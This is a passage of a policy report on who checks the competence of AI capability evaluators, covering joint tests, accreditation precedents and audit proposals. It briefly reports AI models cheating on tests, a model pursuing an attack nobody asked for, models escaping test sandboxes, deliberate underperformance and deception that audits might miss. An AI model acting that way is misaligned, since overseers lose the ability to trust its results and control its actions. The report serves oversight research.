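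The code puts nobody in charge of deciding who is qualified, which is the job of accreditation, so developers have some room to choose. A developer could get an easy test by hiring a respectable consultancy with one good biologist and little experience of elicitation, or avoid the test by defining "qualified" so narrowly that it found nobody. It is hard to say how often either would happen, since developers also have reasons to want a real test, and a weak evaluator would be embarrassing if the AI Office tested the model later.

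The code does require the tests themselves to show internal validity (the result isn't a product of mistakes in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility, according to a note in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). A laboratory assessor would be familiar with most of this.

### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain is coordinating it in 2026. China and Germany aren't members, although Britain and Germany made a joint statement on AI safety in June. Global ACI has more than twelve times as many full members as NAAIMES.

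The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and tests in many languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, and the United States didn't take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), which codes each institute's role in the three exercises, found no later one. So by December 2026 the network had gone 17 months without publishing a joint exercise, at a time when one leading model might replace another within weeks.

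*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third exercise. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cybersecurity. In the first strand, the institutes tested how safely two models behaved as agents in nine languages and how well two other models could judge the agents' safety. Human annotators then reviewed the material.

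The human check is sensible, because someone has to test whether the judge models' verdicts are correct. But the annotators could see those verdicts while they worked. A person who has just read that an agent behaved safely is probably a bit more likely to agree, so the comparison may make the judges look more accurate than they are.

These reports don't show which institute tests best. Because agent testing was so new, the institutes concentrated on problems of method and treated the results as secondary. Testing in different languages also makes the results harder to compare. If teams testing in Korean and French got different figures, the model might behave differently in the two languages, one translation might be worse, or one team might have run the test badly.

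During the exercise, the institutes noticed that agents struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up together in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using 12 routine tasks such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They looked at five kinds of leak, including cases where an agent doesn't recognise that a password is sensitive or doesn't consider whether its reader works for the organisation. A pharmacist who gave Pellworth's chatbot access to patient files would want to know about these mistakes, which wouldn't show up in a test of what an attacker could do.

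### How the joint tests differ from proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, laboratories work separately, and organisers repeat the test regularly. A laboratory that scores badly has to find out why, and its accreditation body will ask to see what it did in response.

In the network's exercises, the institutes tested the same models but agreed on the design together. The exercises have no reference value to compare results against and no consequences for a team that does badly, and there are too few to show whether any institute is improving.

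The institutes' exercises had a different purpose, so it would be unfair to call them failed proficiency tests. Laboratories that measure lead in water can compare results because they agreed long ago on what counts as a measurement, but the institutes were still working out what an agent test should look like. Competing for the best score would also have made them less willing to discuss their mistakes. These reasons for not comparing scores were stronger in 2024 than they are now.

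The network published some of what it had learned in *Best Practice*, its first guidance document, in July 2026 after a meeting in Seoul. The document advises third-party evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, check for tests that models have already seen or saturated, and validate automatic grading against human judgement on a sample. It also advises them to record any prompt changes they make to get a better result, along with the reason for each change and its effect.

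The guidance is particularly helpful on whether two laboratories should test a model in the same way, a question that worries metrologists. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but it does not recommend that they always use the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability, so evaluators have to adapt the prompt to each model to find out what it can do. Two teams could therefore follow the guidance and reach different results, but a reader could at least rule out scoring as the cause.

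The guidance also warns against overfitting, in which testers tune their method so closely to one set of tasks that the score no longer reflects the model's general ability. Most discussion of elicitation is about scores that are too low, but testers can also push a score too high by overfitting.

However, the document covers only tests that somebody else has written and that software can grade. It leaves out agents, red teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which are the areas where dangerous capabilities are hardest to judge. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will look at agents next. By February 2026, members had agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but they had not agreed on how to do it. Nobody checks whether evaluators, or the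 institutes themselves, follow the guidance.

Shared software brings the institutes' practices closer together than the guidance does. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. This saves them a lot of work and makes their results easier to compare. But a fault in Inspect could shift all their results in the same direction, and a joint exercise among its users would not reveal it.

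### Institutes and accreditation side by side

| | UK AISI | CAISSI (United States) | EU AI Office | Accreditation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks its competence | No outside body | No outside body | No outside body | Accreditation bodies check certifiers, and other accreditation bodies check them |
| What it publishes | Many evaluations, its methods, software and its own incident | Some evaluations, lately of Chinese models, and guidance | Rules and guidance, but apparently no model evaluation yet | Lists of accredited bodies and some certificates, rarely the evidence |
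| Pass or fail | No | No | Can find that a developer has broken the law | Yes |
| Who pays | The government, about $80 million a year | The government, $10 million a year | The EU budget | Clients pay certifiers, which pay accreditation bodies |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand access, backed by fines | None by right, though a certifier can refuse a certificate |
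| Legal force | None | None, though it supports tests for federal purchasing | Fines, and restriction or withdrawal of a model | Strong where a law requires accreditation or designation, otherwise contractual |
| Independence from developers | Public money, but developers can withhold models | Public money, but developers can withhold models | Public money and legal powers | The client chooses and pays its certifier, but not the accreditation body |
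| Independence from ministers | Part of a government department | Part of a government department, informally reporting to the White House | Part of the European Commission | Usually at arm's length, though governments can still influence it |

The institutes' main advantage is that they examine the model itself. When AISI publishes an evaluation, its staff have chosen the tools, read the transcripts and seen the model cheat. Nobody in the accreditation chain for Anthropic's management certificate needed to do this. If a minister wants to know whether a new model could attack a hospital's network, an institute's report is far better evidence than certificates.

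The institutes also avoid a conflict of interest common in private certification, because developers don't pay them. But they still depend on developers for access to models, and a developer that dislikes a harsh report can stop sharing them. AISI's record is encouraging. It has published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra, and in October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody asked for. Outsiders can't tell whether it has softened or withheld other findings.

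Accreditation bodies have several procedural advantages over the institutes. Any certifier can apply, and the rules are public and change slowly. The institutes choose which models to test. AISI has a few leading developers to keep up with, so it would probably never test Pellworth's model, and Pellworth couldn't insist. The institutes also don't give approvals, so a small company whose model is safe has no way to earn one.

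Accreditation also has stronger recognition across borders, at least on paper, since an AISI evaluation binds no other government. NIST (2026) describes part of its role in the network as advocating for American interests, which doesn't commit it to accepting other members' results. But no standard sets out what another country should do with a result such as "step 17 of 32", so it isn't clear what recognizing it would mean.

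Both accreditation bodies and safety institutes are vulnerable to political control, but safety institutes are more so. Germany's economics ministry decided whether its accreditation body could join Global ACI, but it doesn't decide which certifiers get accredited. A British minister could end Britain's pre-release testing without changing a law, and the White House interrupted that testing for 17 days. The accreditation system would be much harder to shut down, partly because powerful people have little stake in whether a particular certifier of AI management gets accredited.

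Nobody attests the institutes' competence, but this probably matters less for AISI than for the others, because AISI publishes its methods and gives away its software. Outside researchers can find its mistakes, and other evaluators can try to repeat its tests. Most science is checked this way, and it has some advantages over a visit from an assessor every year or so. But neither outside researchers nor an accreditation body can check unpublished work, such as classified tests by the National Security Agency or evaluations that CAISI keeps to itself.

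Accreditation assessors would also catch different mistakes than outside researchers. A researcher reading a published result will notice a strange score sooner than an assessor would. The assessor is more likely to ask who approved internet access for a test and how the institute would know if an agent misused it, and might have asked AISI these questions before August.

### Formal links between the two

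No institute appears to have a formal agreement with an accreditation body on testing AI models. The nearest thing in Britain is a proposal by Cavanaugh and Camilleri that AISI set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure and UKAS certify the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that AISI would need a wider mandate from the government. The plan would let each body do what it is good at, but UKAS would still need assessors who could tell whether a firm met AISI's requirements.

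UK AISI has begun to move towards formal standards without involving accreditation. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes its plan to develop good practice with developers and others that "could later inform formal technical standards". AISI doesn't want to impose requirements. Accreditation bodies need published standards to assess against, so this work might eventually give them something to use, though delays to the EU's standards for high-risk AI suggest it could take years.

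In the United States, NIST houses CAISSI and also runs NVLAP, a long-standing programme that accredits laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. There is no public sign that the two have worked together on capability evaluations.

Germany comes closest to having a legal link between accreditation and model evaluation, because DAkkS may consult members of the same scientific panel whose warnings can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model.

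## Has accreditation kept certifiers competent and honest in other fields?

The oldest accreditations for certifying AI management date from 2024, so it is too early to know whether accreditation catches bad certifiers. Other fields have longer records. Breast implants, factory pollution and smartcards have little in common with language models, but all three are checked by outside assessors whom an authority has approved. The form of approval varied, and accreditation was rarely the only check.

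### Implants that nobody tested

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in nearly every EU country and in Latin America. For years it filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was PIP's notified body and audited its quality system. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014).

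The EU put breast implants in its highest risk class in 2003. For such devices, a notified body could audit the maker's quality system, examine the product's design and return for surveillance. TÜV Rheinland regularly visited the implant maker PIP, but the Commission says the fraud went unnoticed until 2010 because the visits were announced and nobody tested the implants in a laboratory. The law already allowed notified bodies to arrive without warning, but they had never done so.

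The fraud came to light because doctors reported some of the implant ruptures and the French medicines agency noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. It recalled them in March 2010. A scientific committee that advises the Commission later found no convincing data to justify removing intact PIP implants, so the harm may have been smaller than many women feared, though not because of the audits.

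Elisabeth Schmitt, who got PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that the certifier would have discovered the silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. *Defective medical devices* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that a German appeal court found regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious, and that the certifier's work wasn't meant to protect patients.

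Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. It left the question of whether patients could claim damages from a careless notified body to national law.

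Palmer and Campbell find the duty to act on evidence somewhat circular, because the notified body still decides which steps are necessary. National courts had also disagreed about who should pay. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A Paris court ruled the other way a year later.

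An auditor of AI management could miss a fraud in much the same way. Suppose Pellworth never ran its biology tests and made up the 12% score. The reports would carry the right signatures, and an auditor who sampled three of them would find nothing wrong. She could catch the fraud by checking records that the testing team didn't write, such as bills for the computing power the tests would have used, which are probably the closest thing an AI company has to PIP's invoices.

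An AI model's hidden capabilities are harder to detect than the silicone PIP hid, though. A laboratory could have settled the question about PIP by analysing the gel in a few implants from its warehouse, but testers who have the right model and work honestly can still fail to bring out what it can do. The implants' ruptures were also a warning. A model that could help somebody write malware behaves normally for everyone who doesn't ask for malware, so complaints from ordinary customers would be unlikely to reveal that ability.

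### What stricter rules did to the supply of assessors

In February 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed on tighter checks under the existing law. Countries appeared to differ widely in how they designated and monitored notified bodies, and the bodies appeared to differ in how thoroughly they assessed products. The plan called on notified bodies to use their power to make surprise visits, and it provided for teams from several countries and the Commission to inspect the notified bodies.

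These teams carried out 25 voluntary inspections in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014, according to the European Commission's *PIP Action Plan*, and a 2013 regulation made such inspections compulsory. The Commission concluded that the inspections had led authorities to interpret the rules more uniformly, although it was judging its own programme. The teams inspected certifiers directly, whereas peer evaluators in accreditation visit the accreditation body and see only a little of the certifiers' work.

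The EU then replaced the law with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, under which notified bodies needed a new designation. Few had one at first. The figures in the table come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The table counts the certificates that Team-NB's members had issued under the regulation by each year. Most, but not all, notified bodies are members.

| Year | Notified bodies designated | Certificates issued by members so far |
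|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 13,953 |

Three years after the EU adopted the regulation, only 18 firms could issue certificates under it, and the number took another five years to reach 52. Team-NB's data starts in 2020, so it doesn't show how many firms from the old system dropped out.

Manufacturers still wait a long time for certificates. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed every notified body for devices and diagnostic tests. Among those that had certified quality systems under the regulation, 62% typically took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract to issuing the certificate. The process took longer when the product also needed a certificate, with half of the notified bodies taking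 13 to 18 months and about 40% taking more than that.

By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed about 32,000 applications and notified bodies had issued about 18,000 certificates. The queue is smaller than the difference, because some applications concern changes to existing certificates and others ended in refusal or withdrawal. Manufacturers cause part of the delay by filing incomplete applications. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies for devices said that more than half of the applications they received were complete.

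Notified bodies gave 524 reasons for refusing applications. The most common, given 156 times, was that the device fell outside the body's designation, while a lack of resources accounted for only 30. So the maker of an unusual device has fewer notified bodies to choose from than the total number.

More than half of the EU's device companies cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to an EY study described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Some of the dropped products may have been poor, so the cuts may not be purely a loss. In 2025 the number of staff at notified bodies fell for the first time in over ten years. Team-NB reports 8% fewer employees doing assessments and 21% fewer subcontractors. None of these figures measures whether devices became safer, which was the reason for the stricter rules.

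The medical device rules suggest that authorities can examine assessors much more strictly, but that firms may take most of a decade to catch up. The delay would affect AI companies more than most device makers. A hip implant stays the same during a 15-month wait for its certificate, but Pellworth might replace the model behind its chatbot twice in that time, and the notified body would have to decide whether its assessment still applied.

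A firm that learned to test the most advanced AI models would also have only a handful of possible clients, and losing one could ruin it. By contrast, Team-NB's 41 members have about 14,000 clients between them, so a firm that spent years qualifying to certify medical devices could expect plenty of work.

### Auditors whom the client picks and pays

PIP chose its notified body, as developers choose who certifies their AI management. Nobody has shown that this made TÜV Rheinland lenient, and PIP might also have hidden the fraud from a certifier paid by someone else. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on this point.

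Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimneys, and report to the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, team members needed relevant degrees, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

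But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that came under the rule for private auditors. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system, which changed four things over two years:

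- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back, without warning, and repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how close their figures came to the engineers' figures.

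The other 240 plants carried on as before. Near the end of the trial, engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit and 73% just below it, while the engineers found 59% above it. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some auditors still understated pollution, since 39% of their dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same plants.

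Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and each reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The auditors' qualifications, which certification checked, were apparently fine.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In 2015 Gujarat required random assignment of auditors across the state.

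This trial doesn't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor, though people often cite it as proof that clients shouldn't. The researchers tested all the changes as one package because the sample was too small to test each separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers also doubt that some parts would work alone. Without random assignment, for example, plants could still shop for a friendly auditor even if a central fund paid the fee. The trial lasted two years, and engineers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

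Client-paid auditing, then, can fail badly even when the auditors are qualified and certified, if the price is too low and nobody repeats the measurements. Certifiers of AI management work under somewhat better conditions, because accreditation bodies watch some of their audits and minimum audit times limit how far certifiers can undercut each other. But an auditor knows when ANAB is watching, whereas Gujarat's auditors didn't know which of their readings the engineers would repeat.

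The repeat visits would be hard to copy for capability evaluations. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading, but a second team that tests a model with better tools should expect a higher score. If the first team earned a bonus for matching the second, it would lose the bonus for getting more out of the model than the second team did. A bonus for the highest score that others could reproduce might work better, though it would encourage testers to overfit their method to the tasks.

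Random assignment also needs plenty of auditors and clients. In the first year of the study, 42 audit firms audited hundreds of fairly similar plants. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and a new evaluator would need time and security clearance to understand each company's models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. Anyone who proposes a new way to pay AI auditors will have to choose between keeping evaluators who know the company and replacing them before they grow too close to it.

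### Laboratories that need two approvals

Of the older fields, computer security is the most like capability testing, because a laboratory that doesn't try hard enough to break a product will pass a weak one. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. For example, the maker of a smartcard describes what the card protects and against which threats. A laboratory then checks those claims and tries to break the card's protection, and a certifier uses the laboratory's report to decide whether to issue a certificate.

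Under EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, accreditation bodies accredit laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 and certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065. A certificate can offer "substantial" or "high" assurance. *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024), which gives the point of view of Spain's accreditation body, explains that accredited laboratories and certifiers can work at the substantial level without further permission. For the high level, they also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority, the government body responsible for the scheme.

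A laboratory might therefore have to prove its skill twice. To avoid this, the guidance asks accreditation bodies to use, where practical, technical assessors whom the cybersecurity authority would also accept. It also asks them to check whether the authority wants to add its own expert to the assessment team. The assessors and any added expert answer only to the accreditation body during the accreditation, so the body can use their expertise and still make the decision itself.

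The guidance also sets more specific skill requirements than those for certifiers of AI management. Laboratory staff must have defined levels of competence for particular types of technology and classes of security evaluation. The accreditation body's report must list the technologies and evaluation techniques in which the laboratory has demonstrated competence. By contrast, the AI Act's designation rules put all generative AI under one code.

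Laboratories must also keep a security manual, name someone responsible for security and isolate their networks. Network isolation failed in several AI cybersecurity tests in 2026.

The scheme has still had trouble. In 2024 Porres warned other accreditation bodies that requirements on the same subject were spread over several documents, in an order that didn't suit an assessment. Her organisation had to write its own checklist. That June, ENISA (2024), the EU's cybersecurity agency, presented version 1.6 of its documents on accrediting laboratories and certifiers, while its document on authorising them was still at version 0.6. In December 2024 the EU published the accreditation documents, which European Accreditation had helped to prepare.

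These documents didn't settle how to accredit laboratories and define their scopes, which was the subject of the April 2026 workshop. ENISA was already updating the requirements by then, according to European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2026).

The accreditation bodies had trouble with scopes even though they had shared rules and a technical agency that knew the subject, which is a bad sign for AI. A smartcard does a limited number of things, and its maker must state which ones the certificate covers. But users of a language model may discover abilities that its developer never described, so an accreditation body would have trouble listing in advance what a laboratory must be able to test.

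The second approval also depends on an authority with legal power over the laboratories. For smartcards, a country's cybersecurity authority can refuse to let a laboratory work at the high level, even if the laboratory is accredited. Britain's AI Security Institute could probably judge just as well whether a laboratory is competent to test language models, but no law lets it approve or reject one.

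## Who could accredit the evaluators of frontier models?

METR and Apollo Research test frontier models because developers let them, and neither needs official approval to call itself an evaluator. A consultancy that had never tried to bring out a model's hidden abilities could offer the same service. People have proposed that evaluators be vetted by the existing accreditation bodies, a new regulator for auditors, a professional register, a licensing agency or the evaluators themselves. Any scheme has to settle who judges technical skill, who can withdraw approval, who pays, and how quickly the requirements can change.

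### Extending the existing system

Accreditation bodies argue they already know how to accredit evaluators. When ANAB announced NVIDIA's accreditation in June 2026, its executive director, Doug Leonard, said that an AI safety evaluation means little unless the organisation behind it can show that it is competent and impartial. But the announcement concerned robots and other physical AI, which ANAB contrasted with generative AI. UKAS presents its work on AI management certification as support for the British government's plans. Neither appears to have announced a scheme for organisations that test frontier models.

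Existing standards could cover this work. A team that reports scores could apply for accreditation as a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. A team that examines a developer's tests and safeguards and gives a professional judgement is more like an inspection body, the subject of ISO/IEC 17020. Checking a developer's claim, such as that a model scored below the company's own limit, fits ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for verification bodies. METR does all three kinds of work, so it might need three accreditations.

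Accreditors lack a document that lists what a competent evaluator of frontier models must be able to do, like the one ISO/IEC 42006 provides for certifiers of AI management. It would need to cover elicitation, cheating, models that recognise tests, and the isolation of test environments. ISO and IEC would probably take longer to write it than they took to write ISO/IEC 42006, because the subject is harder.

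An accreditation body doesn't have to wait for ISO, though. ANAB accredited NVIDIA's lab largely for inspections against NVIDIA's own manuals, so it could presumably work from requirements written by evaluators or an AI safety institute. It would still need assessors who understood those requirements. It could borrow these assessors from a government agency, as accreditation bodies can for smartcard laboratories.

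### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a new body instead. Miles Brundage of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, led the paper. His co-authors, who don't necessarily agree with every claim, include people from METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Some of these organisations might seek approval from such a body.

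The audits would cover a developer's whole safety and security practice, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would check the company's claims using confidential information, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Brundage and his co-authors define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

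| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Test several versions of a model through an interface, read its reasoning, interview key staff | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Remove all safeguards, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read internal records | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in anything they didn't sample |
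| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Examine any model, process or decision, and monitor continuously | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Inspect without warning, check tamper-evident logs, use several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and it expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but METR was studying the speed of AI research, not the company's overall safety.

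An AAL-2 audit would catch a company that invented its results or published only the flattering ones. It wouldn't necessarily catch Pellworth's mistake, a score of 12% for a model that could reach 60%. An auditor who repeated Pellworth's biology test exactly as Pellworth ran it would also get about 12%, and could truthfully confirm the company's result. Auditors at this level are also supposed to attack the model in ways that go beyond standard tests and look for deliberate underperformance. This might reveal that the model can reach 60%, but only if the auditors are good at elicitation.

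The top two levels aren't feasible yet, for three reasons. First, auditors would have to know that nothing important was missing from what the company showed them. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would need a reliable account of all the company's computing power, and the techniques for proving what a computer was used for are immature. The paper also suggests paying whistleblowers who report an omission.

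Second, a finding has to stay true after the audit, which requires continuous monitoring that detects small changes and triggers a new check. Third, the information that would convince a sceptic is often the information a company most needs to protect, a problem arms inspectors have also faced. Cryptography could eventually let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but the methods are still too slow for practical use at scale.

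The paper projected AAL-3 for early 2027 and AAL-4 for late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and no published audit appears to come close to AAL-3.

Audits at AAL-2 and above would require accredited auditors. A basic qualification would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist endorsements could cover subjects such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. An organisation would qualify on its staff's qualifications and its quality management. People without accreditation could do limited technical work, partly to learn. The endorsement for capability evaluation would cover the skill that ISO/IEC 42006 leaves out. But the paper assigns the programme to "the AI evaluation ecosystem" and doesn't name the people who would examine the first candidates.

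A separate "auditor of auditors" would supervise the arrangement. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation. It would be a non-profit that could pay more than a government does, but a government would have the final say on its standards.

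The body could test an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work, much as engineers repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. This is the proposal's best feature because it checks results as well as procedures. But a second team with better tools could get a higher score, so the body would have to decide how large a gap between the scores counts as failure.

Nobody has created such a body, and the paper acknowledges that passing the laws for it may take time. It recommends that, until then, companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists fund public reports on the quality of auditors at least every three months.

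### Britain starts with people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the British government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, or relying on UKAS to accredit firms. It thought the first had the most potential in the near term.

The government's main objection to accreditation was that there were few standards to accredit anyone against. Assurance firms also offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write. Certifying methods could suggest that experts agreed on best practice when they didn't, and could shut out small firms. The government cited a 2021 survey about Common Criteria, in which companies said certifying a security product took six months to a year on average. Many firms had decided against certification because of the cost.

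Registering people has drawbacks too. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body or a binding standard, because nobody had settled what an AI assurance professional should know. It started instead with a consortium to work out the skills, and pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which assesses cybersecurity staff against a common professional standard. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), professionalising a field usually means training or certification, and can also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices.

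Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the government launched the consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the fund in July. In September, Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, told a conference that the AI industry needed to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The government website now labels the roadmap a policy of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so the current government may change the plan.

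*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, suggests that firms could move more quickly by applying existing rules such as ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, though it adds that people disagree about whether this is enough. ISAE 3000 would help an auditor gather and report evidence, but it wouldn't explain how to elicit a model's abilities.

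Starting with people makes sense when the main shortage is of skills. It is a weaker answer for frontier models, because a good evaluation also depends on the organisation. A register of qualified individuals would probably not have stopped Claude models from reaching the real internet during cybersecurity tests, because a partner had misconfigured the test environment. The roadmap was also written for the whole assurance market, from recruitment software to hospitals, and a certificate suited to that market might not be much evidence that its holder can test the most capable models.

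### Licensing by law

American legislators have gone further than anyone else in writing rules for private evaluators. Many of their bills refer to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI.

| Law or bill | Status | Who approves evaluators | Must developers hire one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, audits start 1 January 2028 | Nobody | Yes, every year, if they are large frontier developers |
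| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026, register due by 1 January 2029 | The same agency registers AI auditors | No |
| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | Signed April 2026 | Nobody yet, as the law orders a study | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 | A pilot programme for IVOs | No |
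| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A federal centre would license IVOs | Yes, twice a year |

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor must check whether a company complies with the law's section on published safety frameworks. The auditor must be independent, have suitable experience and get all the materials it needs. But the company chooses its auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The company may also redact the report before sending it to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

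The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a familiar phrase in accounting. For frontier AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* found no universally accepted criteria that were detailed enough. Two Illinois auditors could therefore apply quite different tests to the same company.

California did the opposite, approving evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. Under SB 813, applicants must show the state agency their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise on staff and can manage conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing evaluators for reasons that include false statements, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on their competence.

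AB 1405 is closer to a register of businesses. From 2029, anyone selling or carrying out the audits it covers in California must register, pay a fee and meet independence rules, and the agency can remove anyone who breaks the law from the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The summary of the law doesn't mention a test of technical skill. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a company that only measures what a model can do might not have to register.

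An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. A later version dropped that protection and would have created a state commission to set standards. The final version dropped the commission too.

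The protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the commission's seven members couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law instead gives the work to an agency that must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

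Virginia scaled back its plans in the same way. One version of the bill (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) would have had the state's IT agency license IVOs. The law the governor signed only directs a legislative commission to evaluate the idea, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813. Fathom also backed Connecticut's pilot, which is voluntary.

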